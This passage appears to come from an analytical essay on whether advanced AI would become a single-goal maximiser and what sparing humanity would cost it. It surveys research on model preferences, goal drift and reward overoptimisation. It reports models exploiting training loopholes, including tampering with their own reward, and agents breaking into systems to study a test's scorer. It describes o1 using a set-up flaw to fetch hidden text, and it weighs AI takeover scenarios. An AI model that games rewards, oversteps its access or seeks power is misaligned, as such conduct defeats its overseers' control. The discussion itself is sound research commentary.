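But the models could not answer that they had no preference. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) gave 24 models that option. It asked them to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, first in the abstract and then in 3,000 written dilemmas. When the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", each did so in at least 48 per cent of the abstract comparisons, and some did so every time.

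Those extra answers changed the results. When Llama 3.1 405B could decline to rank values in the abstract, the correlation between the values it endorsed and its choices in the dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below, because they made so few definite choices to compare. A ranking from forced choices can therefore make a model's preferences look more definite than they are.

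An honest paperclip maximiser would also answer "depends" if asked to rank truthfulness and privacy, since either might lead to more paperclips, so this answer isn't quite evidence against a single goal. To find out a model's goals, it helps to watch it choose between tasks it will actually have to do.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models from ten providers choose tasks and then carry them out. In one experiment, a model could do a short or a long version of the same job, such as sorting 20 words or 40. Some jobs were tedious, like sorting words or converting temperatures, and others were creative, like writing metaphors or crossword clues. For answers of the same length, models chose the short version more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative. The difference was larger in models with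 greater general capability.

In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Nearly all of them favoured questions that asked them to explain concepts and avoided ones that asked for product recommendations or ethical judgements. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite categories was typically over 600 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. A 600-point gap means choosing the favourite about 97 per cent of the time. The models also avoided obscene questions and those whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear. When offered professional tasks, they tended to choose scientific and technical work over real estate work.

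The models most preferred the category that Wang and colleagues call leisure. To create it, the researchers told each model to write whatever it wanted, then composed questions that would call for that kind of writing. Models almost always chose these over questions from real people. This may be partly because a language model helped compose the leisure questions, and the models preferred well-written questions in general. Several models also strongly tended to pick an option because of its position on the page, though the analysis corrects for this.

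A paperclip maximiser would value metaphors only as a means to making paperclips. These models have dozens of mild and strong preferences, and Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't easily explain many of them. For example, the models avoid tedious work even though developers often reward them for doing it. More capable models also had stronger and more consistent preferences, which agrees with the earlier finding about hypothetical choices. So models can become more consistent without their preferences reducing to a single goal.

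### What happens when the task goes on

A short test can't show whether a model keeps several aims in balance over time. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) put language models in simple simulated worlds where the right policy was to avoid excess. In one, a model had to harvest a renewable resource without exhausting it. In others, it had to keep one or more quantities near a target, as a body does with its temperature, or divide its effort between goods with diminishing returns.

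Suppose a model's score is √*a* + √*b* and it has 100 units to divide between *a* and *b*. An even split scores about 14.1 and putting everything into *a* scores 10, so a good maximiser of this score would divide the units evenly.

The models often behaved sensibly for many steps and clearly understood the instructions, but then they overshot the targets, or dropped all but one of their objectives and increased that one without limit. Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that the models weren't just becoming confused, because the failures consistently resembled runaway optimisation.

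The models' behaviour does resemble a maximiser's, but a model could behave this way without having a goal. Language models continue patterns in the text before them, and after fifty moves that text consists largely of the model's own moves. If the last ten were "increase", the model may well choose it again. Pihlakas and Kuriakose themselves list oscillations in which a model imitates itself among the typical failures. A maximiser that met an obstacle would look for a way round it, whereas a model acting from habit would probably repeat the move that no longer worked. The first version of the study also tested only two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in ten runs of a hundred steps for each task. The study still counts against the assumption that a system which starts out balanced will stay balanced, and a machine that emptied a fishery out of habit would do as much damage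 as one that did so in pursuit of a goal.

Similar evidence comes from models that start with one explicit goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal and then pressured them to pursue competing ones. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in the hardest setting. Unlike a paperclip maximiser, all of the agents drifted to some extent, and they drifted more as their record grew longer and they became more prone to copying patterns in it.

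### Are the failures consistent?

If a capable model fails because it wants the wrong thing, it should fail in the same direction every time. If it fails because it is muddled, its mistakes should scatter. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which of these happens by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how widely its results scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the variance divided by the total error.

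Suppose someone repeatedly orders exactly 100 paperclips. A machine that always makes 120 has a bias of 20 and no variance, so its squared error is 400 and its incoherence is 0. A machine that makes 80 half the time and 120 the other half is right on average. Its squared error is also 400, but all of it comes from variance, so its incoherence is 1. A third machine that alternates between 110 and 130 has a bias of 20 and a variance of 100, so its squared error is 500 and its incoherence is 0.2.

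Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They ran the models at least 30 times on each question. The errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held even among attempts at the same question, where the longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but their errors varied more.

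In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves in steps towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

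Critics objected to almost every part of this, starting with the word "incoherent". RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, points out that the measure is only a ratio. A superb agent that rarely makes mistakes would count as highly incoherent if those mistakes were random, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. A commenter adds that good play in many games is deliberately random, so an excellent bluffer would also score as incoherent. One of the researchers replied in the same discussion that "coherence" had been a confusing name, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence.

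RobertM also disputes the claim about size, arguing that in most of the experiments coherence increased with size or stayed the same. In another reply, someone on the researchers' side says that more intelligent systems were less coherent in two settings out of three. But one of those was the toy problem with the curved surface, and the other was a survey of people's impressions of animals, organisations, famous humans and AI models. Both are weak evidence, and for actual language models the results support only the claim that greater size doesn't reliably make errors more consistent.

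The result about long reasoning is firmer, but it has a rival explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the possible answers than a short one can. If so, the scatter would come from the questions and reveal little about the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the observation but argues that the single measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

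Hägele and colleagues acknowledge the limitation that matters most for the paperclip story, which is that they chose tasks with a clear right answer, where they believe training had rewarded the right thing. They divide bias into the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what its training rewarded and what people intended. If developers reward the wrong thing, the second gap doesn't shrink as models improve, and the researchers worry that it would come to make up most of the bias. Their evidence therefore bears mainly on Yudkowsky's version of the story, in which training produces a goal that nobody chose. It is no reason to worry less about Bostrom's version, in which the programmers ask for the wrong thing.

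### Pursuing the score

Developers reward slightly the wrong thing because they can't ask a person to judge every output. Instead, they often train a second network, called a reward model, as a proxy for human judgement. It predicts which answers people would prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when a model optimises such a proxy too hard. They used one large reward model to stand in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The proxy score kept rising. The true score rose at first and then fell. When they optimised by generating many answers and keeping the one that the proxy liked best, the change in the true score followed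 the curve

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far the model's answers have moved from its original ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. If α is 2 and β is 0.25, the true score peaks at 4 when *d* is 4, and the whole gain is lost by the time *d* reaches 8. Larger reward models and more data reduced the damage. The true score rises and falls as it does in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of proxies, though the only loss here is in the quality of some text.

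Later work studies models that exploit flaws in their training tasks rather than just drifting away from good answers. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with hidden loopholes, including one that let the model tamper with its own reward and one that let it grade itself. Models trained by reinforcement learning often learned to use the loopholes without being told to. Models can also focus on scoring systems outside training. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a security test. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked.

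These models may pursue a high score the way the paperclip maximiser pursues paperclips. But a model that has often scored higher by examining the scorer could instead have picked up a habit of examining scorers. The habit and the goal would produce the same behaviour in any test that has a scorer.

### Tenacity and goals

Yudkowsky thinks that training on hard problems produces tenacity whether or not anyone intends it. His example in the MIRI essay about sunlight is o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI tested on a computer security exercise. The model had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but the program had failed to start. It scanned the network and found that a mistake in the test's set-up gave it access to the system that launched such programs. After failing to repair the broken program, it started a new copy with an instruction to print the hidden text.

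Developers had trained o1 by reinforcing chains of reasoning that ended in right answers, which taught it to notice errors, go back and try another way. Yudkowsky argues that these skills are the components of tenacity, so a model that uses them on ordinary problems couldn't easily lack them when it meets a broken server. He compares o1 with Stockfish, a chess program that fights for every pawn although it has no feelings about pawns. A version that sometimes let its opponent have a pawn would be more complicated to build. He also doubts that a model without this tenacity could find the cures for cancer that AI companies advertise.

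This is a good explanation of why models keep trying, but Stockfish also shows that persistence is far from enough to make a paperclip maximiser. It tries relentlessly to win each game, but it has never tried to acquire a second computer or stop anyone from ending the match. An agent can be relentless about its task without having any goal that outlasts the task. To become like the paperclip maximiser, o1 would have to pursue a permanent and unlimited goal with the same persistence.

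Other researchers doubt that training does this. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alexander Turner, who worked on the off-switch result, argued that reward is primarily a signal that strengthens whatever thinking led to it, and needn't become something the system wants. A child paid to practise the piano may grow up to love music or to hate it, and neither is the same as loving money. On this view, a trained mind is a collection of habits and preferences, each active in certain situations. The aversion to tedious work in Wang and colleagues' experiment fits this view quite well, since a model that cared only about what training had rewarded would have no reason to avoid such work.

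People are the obvious example of minds without a single goal. One commenter in the RobertM discussion finds it contrived to describe a human life as the increasingly skilful pursuit of one grand project. People get better at each thing they do and take up new interests that don't have to serve the old ones. The same commenter still expects AI to be extremely dangerous, because when a much more capable creature with any preferences about how things should be moves in next to an anthill, the ants' preferences soon stop mattering.

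Hägele and colleagues offer a more abstract reason to doubt that training produces maximisers. Steadily optimising one fixed thing accounts for a vanishingly small fraction of the ways a complicated system could behave. RobertM replies, with an answer from Claude, that the same is true of writing grammatical English, and training produces systems that do that. In the discussion, one of the researchers accepts this and says the point was that every useful property takes work. AI companies are working hard on systems that can carry out long projects, so they are working on at least part of what a maximiser needs.

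Training could therefore produce a system that is tenacious and has many preferences. Whether it would come to resemble the paperclip maximiser depends on how those preferences changed as it became able to examine and rebuild itself. They might continue to restrain one another, or one of them, perhaps the one with the slowest-diminishing returns, might end up directing all the system's tenacity, as happens to the agent with one unlimited want. Experiments on present models can't settle which would happen, because these models don't rebuild themselves from a position of unchallenged power.

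Capable systems with many preferences exist, so intelligence at the present level doesn't require a single goal. Models trained to be helpful have also exploited loopholes and drifted into excess, so good behaviour in a short conversation is poor evidence of how a model will behave during a long task. It is much harder to draw conclusions about superintelligence from these findings. One of the hot mess researchers argues in the RobertM discussion that measured trends will predict such systems better than thought experiments can, since trends found in small models have often held in much larger ones. That is a fair reason to collect the measurements. But a trend in how errors scatter on examination questions doesn't measure goals, and a system hiding its aims could answer every question correctly.

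The experiments also cover only a small range of choices. Yudkowsky imagines a friend who shows no sign of wanting to run the universe. Nobody has ever offered it to him, so we can't infer much from his lack of interest. The longest job in the experiment on tedium contained 160 items. A model that preferred 80 of them might have had enough, or might have disliked the work. In either case, we still wouldn't know how much it would take of something it liked if a galaxy's worth were available.

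## How much of the universe could it reach, and what would a reserve cost it?

A paperclip maximiser could never reach most galaxies, and more move out of reach every year. Sparing the Earth would delay its expansion, and most of what it would lose by doing so is the galaxies that move out of reach during the delay.

### Galaxies that no probe can catch

The distances between groups of galaxies are growing, and the growth is speeding up. Cosmologists attribute the acceleration to dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills space. A probe's journey to a distant galaxy therefore gets longer while the probe travels.

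The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, works out how far such a probe could ever get. He uses the standard model of cosmology, in which distances will eventually double every 12 billion years. For a rough version of his calculation, suppose that they already do, and plot the journey on a map that shows the galaxies at their present distances. In the first 12 billion years, light crosses about 8.7 billion light years of the map. In the next 12 billion it crosses only half as much, because everything is now twice as far apart, and then half as much again:

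8.7 + 4.3 + 2.2 + … ≈ 17.3 billion light years

The total never exceeds 17.3 billion light years, however long the light travels. Ord's exact figure, which uses the actual history of the universe's expansion, is 16.5 billion light years. A probe travelling at almost the speed of light could reach about 20 billion galaxies within that distance, containing between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. A probe that maintained half that speed would get half as far and reach an eighth as many galaxies.

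The sphere contains less than 5 per cent of the galaxies that astronomers can observe. They can see the others because their light left long ago, when those galaxies were much closer. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph, are already too far away for us ever to see them as they are today.

More than 95 per cent of the visible galaxies would be out of reach of a paperclip maximiser from Earth, so anyone living there would be safe from it. But these galaxies aren't a reserve, because the agent doesn't choose to leave them, and nobody else from Earth could ever use them either.

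For his figures, Ord assumes that dark energy never changes, but recent surveys have cast some doubt on that. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey don't quite fit the standard model. *Beyond j=1* (2026) describes results from another survey that, combined with other measurements, favour changing dark energy at a level that chance alone would rarely produce. In *Dark energy could be fading*, Schilling (2026) mentions a remote possibility that the expansion will reverse and the universe will collapse. But Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) reports that a newer result has moved part of the evidence back towards the standard model.

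A modest change in dark energy would make little difference here, since the reachable universe stays finite as long as the expansion keeps accelerating. If the acceleration stopped permanently, probes could keep reaching new galaxies for ever, and the agent would probably lose even less from a short delay than it does on Ord's figures.

### The cost of setting out

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) wanted to sharpen the puzzle of why we see no aliens, so in *Eternity in six hours* they first asked how hard it would be for humans to send self-copying machines to every galaxy within reach.

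Their plan starts with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power mining machines, which throw material into space, where other machines turn it into mirrors that collect more sunlight and beam power back for more mining. Each batch of material takes five years to process, but growth is exponential, so the whole planet is dismantled in 31 years. The mirrors form a Dyson swarm, a cloud of collectors that catches most of the Sun's light. Electromagnetic guns then use this energy to fire probes straight at their target galaxies. Each probe carries a rocket for braking and a replicator, which lands on an asteroid or planet and copies itself.

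Armstrong and Sandberg assume a replicator of 30 grams and take 500 tonnes as an upper limit. The launch times below are calculated as if the project uses all the energy the swarm collects.

| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies reached | Launch time, 30-gram replicators | Launch time, 500-tonne replicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
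| 99% | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

This estimate of reachable galaxies is far lower than Ord's mainly because it counts only bright galaxies and assumes that probes coast, so the expansion of the universe gradually slows them.

None of these machines exists, and Armstrong and Sandberg admit that their fission rocket may be too efficient to be a conservative guess. But even if they had underestimated the energy a thousandfold, the longest launch with small replicators would still take only eight months. The plan leaves the Earth intact, so an agent that wanted to spare us could still send probes to every galaxy within reach. An indifferent agent wouldn't stop at Mercury, since the Earth has about eighteen times as much mass.

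### Paying in sunlight

The most generous of the small reserves is the living Earth, with its oceans and forests. It needs sunlight. Its share of the Sun's output is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit. With distances in metres, that is

πR² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. If the agent let that light through during a six-hour launch, the launch would take ten millionths of a second longer. With the heaviest replicators it would take almost three minutes longer. The agent would also have to shade the Earth or send its waste heat elsewhere, because a swarm closer to the Sun than we are would otherwise give off most of the energy it caught as heat and roast the planet.

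Letting sunlight through is no use if the agent takes the Sun apart. *On Eating the Sun* argues that a superintelligence would want the Sun's mass to turn into computers, and that the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light years. Sparing the Sun therefore means giving up more than leaving a gap in a swarm does, at least while the agent is confined to this neighbourhood. Once the agent has spread, the Sun is only one of at least 10²¹ stars.

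A cheaper reserve would keep people alive in shelters while the agent boiled the oceans. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts. The Sun puts out 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, which makes the share

8 × 10¹¹ / 3.8 × 10²⁶ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁵

or 2 parts in a million billion. That covers only the energy in people's food, and growing the food takes far more. As a more generous allowance, the agent could let them have the 12 trillion watts that Ord says humanity controls today, and this would still be only about 3 parts in a hundred trillion.

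Uploads, which are people's minds run as software after the agent has scanned their brains, would need the smallest reserve. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the connections in one brain would fill 100 terabytes, and that a gram of diamond could in theory store 5 × 10²² bits by using two kinds of carbon atom as ones and zeros. At that density, the data for everyone alive would fit into about 130 grams. Running the minds would also take energy, and many people wouldn't regard being scanned as surviving.

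### Paying in time

All these figures leave out delay, which is probably the main loss. An agent that takes care of the Earth may have to build its industry more slowly, and galaxies move out of reach while it builds. Ord calculates that the reachable universe loses about three galaxies a year, or one part in five billion of its volume. The proportion is much the same for slower probes.

| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost |
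|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 part in 44 trillion |
| 2 days | about 1 part in a trillion |
| 1 month | 1 part in 60 billion |
| 1 year | 1 part in 5 billion |
| 5 years | 1 part in a billion |

A month's delay would therefore put a quarter of a galaxy out of the maximiser's reach, which on Ord's figures means at least ten billion stars. To leave the Earth its sunlight, the maximiser would give up less than a billionth of one star's output.

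Nate Soares, who built the region model with Benson-Tilsen, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that burning the biosphere for fuel would speed an agent up and so let it reach more galaxies. He recalls, without having checked it for years, that burning a square metre of living things yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. If that is right, burning all life on Earth would yield about as much energy as the planet gets from ten days of sunlight. An agent with a Dyson swarm would collect that much in less than half a millisecond, so burning the biosphere would help it only before it had a swarm.

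In the discussion of Soares's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls this gain a rounding error. He worries more about the by-products of very fast industrial growth, which could wreck the climate long before anyone built a swarm. He guesses that keeping the Earth liveable would slow the agent by closer to a month than a year, and that killing humans would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. At Ord's rate, a month's delay comes to 17 trillionths, which is within that range.

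Ryan Greenblatt reaches similar estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He thinks that keeping people physically alive would probably delay the agent by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the agent's resources. Keeping people in shelters would take less than that, and keeping them as uploads would take the least, perhaps a trillionth.

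The two men agree closely, but this isn't strong evidence, because both guessed the length of the delay and Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort. Ord's conversion from time to galaxies is much firmer, if the standard model holds, and it implies that the loss would be tiny even if the guesses were badly wrong. If the agent needed the Sun's mass before it could send out probes, it could spare the Sun by waiting until its machines had reached the next star, 4.25 light years away. At half the speed of light the journey would take eight and a half years, and the agent would lose nearly 2 billionths of the galaxies it could otherwise reach. Sparing us would have to delay it by 5,000 years for the loss to reach a millionth.

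By the same arithmetic, leaving one average galaxy out of 20 billion to other values would lose the agent as much as a three-month delay. An agent willing to wait three months for the Earth's sake could instead give up something the size of the Milky Way, if it cared about other values having room and not only about people surviving. The loss grows with the size of the reserve, so leaving a tenth of the galaxies would lose the agent a tenth of everything, which is at least a hundred million times Greenblatt's figure for sparing the Earth.

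Two kinds of agent would lose far more from a short delay. The impatient agent, whose paperclips lose 1 per cent of their value each year, would lose about 1 part in 1,200 of that value by waiting a month, which is fifty million times the loss in galaxies. An agent in a race would lose even more. If two equal rivals each double their industry every month and later divide the universe in proportion to what they have built, one that holds back for a month to protect the Earth ends up with a third of the universe instead of half. Christiano thinks this sort of conflict is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover, and Greenblatt also lists such a race among the cases where a weak motive to keep people alive would fail. The loss is small for a patient agent whose rivals are weak, absent or willing to coordinate.

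### The cost of guarding people

People are also clever, and if they have just built one superintelligence, they could build another. Soares argues that an agent that let them live would have to watch everyone closely enough to stop them, while they tried to evade it. He thinks taking them apart sounds much easier.

Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, replies that several superintelligent police per person would not use much energy compared with the people's own bodies. If each person had ten guards using 100 watts each, the guards would need 8,000 gigawatts in total, about 2 parts in a hundred trillion of the Sun's output. The agent would also need robots and control of the shelters' machinery, but it would have plenty of both for its other work.

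Soares and Shulman can both be right, because removing people may well be easier than policing them, while policing them may also take very few resources. An agent indifferent to people would choose whichever option took fewer resources, but one that had some reason to keep them alive would, on Shulman's figures, easily have enough to police them.

However, the agent may lose more from the risk of its guards failing than from the electricity. Christiano claims that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources and have much less than a one in a billion chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it. If the inconvenience were losing everything, a one in a billion chance would mean an expected loss of a billionth of the agent's resources, as much as it would lose from a five-year delay. Most failures would be much milder, and once probes had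 left for other galaxies, people on Earth would have little hope of catching them. The danger is greatest early on, when the agent is still weak and killing people might improve its chances most. Greenblatt doubts that a very small motive to spare people would save many lives at that stage.

### A billionaire and $77

Tipler argued that the agent would leave the Earth alone because it is such a tiny part of what the agent could have. Yudkowsky reports the same argument from supporters of effective accelerationism ("e/acc"), a movement that wants faster AI development.

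In the MIRI essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an agent wouldn't spare the Earth's sunlight merely because it is a tiny share of the Sun's output. He compares that share to $77 out of the $170 billion held by Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. Nobody expects Arnault to send them $77 just because he can afford it. An agent that lets sunlight through to the Earth has slightly less energy for everything else it wants.

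The obvious objections to the comparison rely on cases where somebody cares at least a little about what the money is spent on. Rich people give money away, and humanity spends far more than a trillionth of its resources, which Christiano points out is only about $100 a year, on things that most of us hardly care about, such as treating fictional characters well. Yudkowsky accepts that Arnault would spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted it, but says the reason would be almost entirely that he wanted it. Even if Arnault gave away $77 at a time at random until his money ran out, he could make only about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are many more possible things to spend it on.

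I think Yudkowsky is right about this narrow point. The more resources a paperclip maximiser has, the smaller the Earth is as a share of them. But the maximiser values the total number of paperclips, and turning the Earth into one-gram paperclips would add about 6 × 10²⁷ to that total.

More space could even make things worse for us. If the reachable universe had twice its present radius, about four times as many galaxies would move out of reach each year, though they would be a smaller part of the total. A month's delay could then lose an agent more paperclips than the fixed number at which it valued our survival.

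Abundance helps when an agent is willing to give up some share of its resources for us. If it would give up a millionth, it could wait 5,000 years for our sake and could easily spare the Earth. If it would give up only a trillionth, it could wait about two days. On Greenblatt's estimates, that might be enough for uploads, but quite possibly not for the oceans and forests. This willingness would have to come from the agent's own values or from outside pressure. Without either, it would take the Earth even if sparing it meant making just one fewer paperclip.

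## Would it care enough about others to leave a reserve?

A pure paperclip maximiser would never leave a reserve out of kindness, because it values nothing but paperclips. But a superintelligence could want something equally strange and also care slightly about people. Caring slightly here means being willing to spend only a millionth to a trillionth of its resources on the welfare of weaker beings. Keeping people alive would probably reduce what a patient agent could otherwise have by less than a billionth, so even slight care might save us.

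Nate Soares and Paul Christiano argued about this in 2023, in the comments under an essay in which Soares claimed that AIs won't value the flourishing of all sorts of beings unless somebody manages to make them. Christiano did not dispute this, but he objected to the impression, which he thought Soares and Yudkowsky often gave, that an AI would almost certainly care so little about humans that it would kill them for their atoms.

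### A millionth for weaker beings

Christiano calls an agent kind if it spends something on helping existing weak beings get what they want. Someone who only enjoys looking at cows might prefer improved cow-shaped objects, but most people care a little about what actual cows want. People kill cows for things they value, such as beef, but Christiano doesn't think they would do it for an arbitrarily small gain. He is confident that humanity as a whole would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on the wishes of weaker beings, though cows would get only a small part of that.

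If he is right, humans, the only highly intelligent species we know of, are at least a million times kinder than an AI that would spend less than a trillionth of its resources on others. He understood Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90 per cent sure that AI would spend that little, and he couldn't see why they were so confident.

He also argued that messy minds get more chances to be kind. Suppose an AI ends up with 1,000 separate preferences, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of being a kind one. If they are independent, the probability that at least one is kind is

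1 − (499/500)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

Existing language models seem to have many preferences. But if a single feature of training determines all thousand preferences at once, the probability falls to 1 in 500. A kind preference also needs some resources to act on. Christiano suggests thinking of a mind partly as an economy in which each preference has a budget, so a kind preference would get its share. In a mind that instead adds up the scores from its preferences, one with a small weight can get nothing.

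One objection is that people single out kindness because they happen to have it, so their having it doesn't show that it is common. This would be a good objection if the question were whether AIs will like art. Christiano replies that any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI will be kind, whatever the species itself is like, so we didn't choose the question because of our own character. This seems right, although a single example still can't tell us much about how common kindness is.

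Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent, and he thought a takeover would probably be a mistake even if it didn't. He objected to people putting the figure close to 100 per cent.

### Caring about people in the wrong way

Soares granted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on giving existing weak beings what they want, "in precisely the right way", people now alive would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. He doubted that it would do this in the right way.

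The AI might grant everybody's wishes up to some limit, and perhaps only the most careful people would survive what they wished for. It might try to satisfy a baby's preferences but not let the baby grow up. It could go by what people say they want, what their choices reveal, or what they would want if they were wiser and better informed. Soares accepts that a superintelligence could work out which of these we would endorse, but it would act on whichever one it happened to care about.

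Soares and Yudkowsky give more examples in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI might hold humanity to the moral views of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous of them. It might scan everyone's brain, put the uploads in a simulated world and leave them alone, so that whoever first mastered the system could rule the others until the stars died out. They don't predict any of these outcomes, and expect the AI wouldn't care about us even in these ways.

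They also distinguish between giving human values a low weight and having only some of them. An agent of the first kind cares a little about everything that matters to people. Training might instead produce an agent that cares about only a few fragments of what we value, such as smiling faces. Giving that agent more resources to pursue those fragments wouldn't produce a life anyone would want.

An AI might set aside a billionth of its resources to make as many contented humans as possible, and still kill us. If it could run a thousand simple, contented replicas on the energy that one of us uses, it would get a thousand times as much of what it wants by replacing us. Soares wrote in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?* that he found it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something roughly like humans, but he counts being replaced by an optimised copy as being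 killed.

Soares doubted that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He said he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into creatures that understood friendship. He guessed that if we met a young alien species, we would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than give it what it asked for. Another participant said he would spend a large fraction of his money to end factory farming but wouldn't mind a future with no chickens.

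Oliver Habryka, who also took part, expected that after enough reflection he would see no reason to favour the beings who happened to be alive in 2022 over better ones who could exist instead. Christiano answered that this was a claim about human nature that most people would find very doubtful. He didn't believe that humanity would lose 99 per cent of its kindness to existing beings by thinking for longer. His argument seems stronger, since few parents would swap their child for a happier one. But Habryka's view shows that an intelligent and well-meaning agent, even a human one, could conclude that it had no reason to spare us.

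### Asking whether the help is welcome

Christiano thought Soares had made ordinary kindness sound much stranger than it is. In his view, most people who try to help some creatures and find that the creatures hate it will try something else. He allowed that some utilitarians, who aim to produce as much welfare as possible, might "help" humanity in a way most of us would find as bad as murder. But he thought most people would ask the beneficiaries first, and wouldn't kill them after learning that they didn't want to die.

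Christiano imagined weaker creatures wondering what would happen when humans arrived. One thinks the humans care a little and gain nothing by killing anyone, so they may leave the creatures a trillionth of the universe and let them get on with their lives. Another is certain the humans will have strong opinions about how the creatures ought to live and will impose changes as bad as death. Christiano thought the second creature was unreasonable, because people who try to respect others' preferences usually care about others' independence too.

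Soares replied that the creatures might welcome every step and still end up in a state they would have rejected at the start. He compared them to teenagers with foolish philosophies who get the power to commit themselves permanently. Asking for consent doesn't prevent this, because the teenagers would consent.

Someone else in the discussion asked why the helper couldn't just leave the aliens alone if it was worried about ruining them. Leaving them alone is probably the best answer to Soares's long list of ways to go wrong, since most of them come from an AI that does too much for people. A commenter on Soares's other essay suggested that an AI trained on human culture might acquire a general respect for the boundaries of other beings. It wouldn't want to create humans if there were none, but it would respect the boundaries of any humans or octopus people it found. That is a simpler goal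 than human flourishing. However, an AI that was taking the Sun's light would have to do more than leave us alone, because the Earth wouldn't stay habitable by itself.

Doing what weaker beings want can also make the helper worse at helping. In a chapter about humans aligned with ants, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer takes alignment to mean doing what the ants would want, according to the ants' own concepts. In one version, the humans never develop a theory of infectious disease, so they don't know what to do when a bad disease strikes. We might want a superintelligence to know more than we do about disease but defer to us about how to live, and it isn't obvious how to separate the two.

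By the end of the exchange, Soares had moved slightly towards thinking that an AI with more or less random goals would keep existing humans and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them. He thought the argument plausibly made this at least 1 in 1,000 likely, and he didn't know where he would settle. He also accepted that saying everyone will die could be misleading if he didn't mention that an AI might store people's brains and run them later, and he considered adding footnotes about it.

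Christiano agreed that this mattered for an AI that would spend only a trillionth of its resources on kindness, but thought that at a billionth, people needn't die at all. Another participant suggested that if an AI could have a trillionth part of kindness, it could also have a trillionth part of enjoying power over others or its enemies' suffering. He thought he might prefer being killed to living under the sum of such desires. Christiano had little to say against this. He answered that an AI could well care about what happens to humans in ways that conflict with what we want, and that he was disputing only the claim that it would probably be indifferent to us.

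### Ten accidents or one

Yudkowsky expects no kindness from AI because he thinks human kindness came from a long series of accidents. Christiano summarised the argument before answering it. Our ancestors needed to trade favours, but they weren't clever enough to track exactly who owed what or who was related to whom, so they evolved a general warmth towards the people around them. They understood other people by imagining themselves in their place. They acquired religions and came to believe in moral facts. By the time they were clever enough to see that kindness didn't always benefit them, there was little time left for evolution to remove it. On Christiano's reading, this led Yudkowsky to give aliens perhaps a 5 per cent chance of being kind, and AI roughly zero.

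Christiano thought the long list of causes was instead a reason to expect kindness. If ten separate things each make a species a bit kinder, most species will have had some of them.

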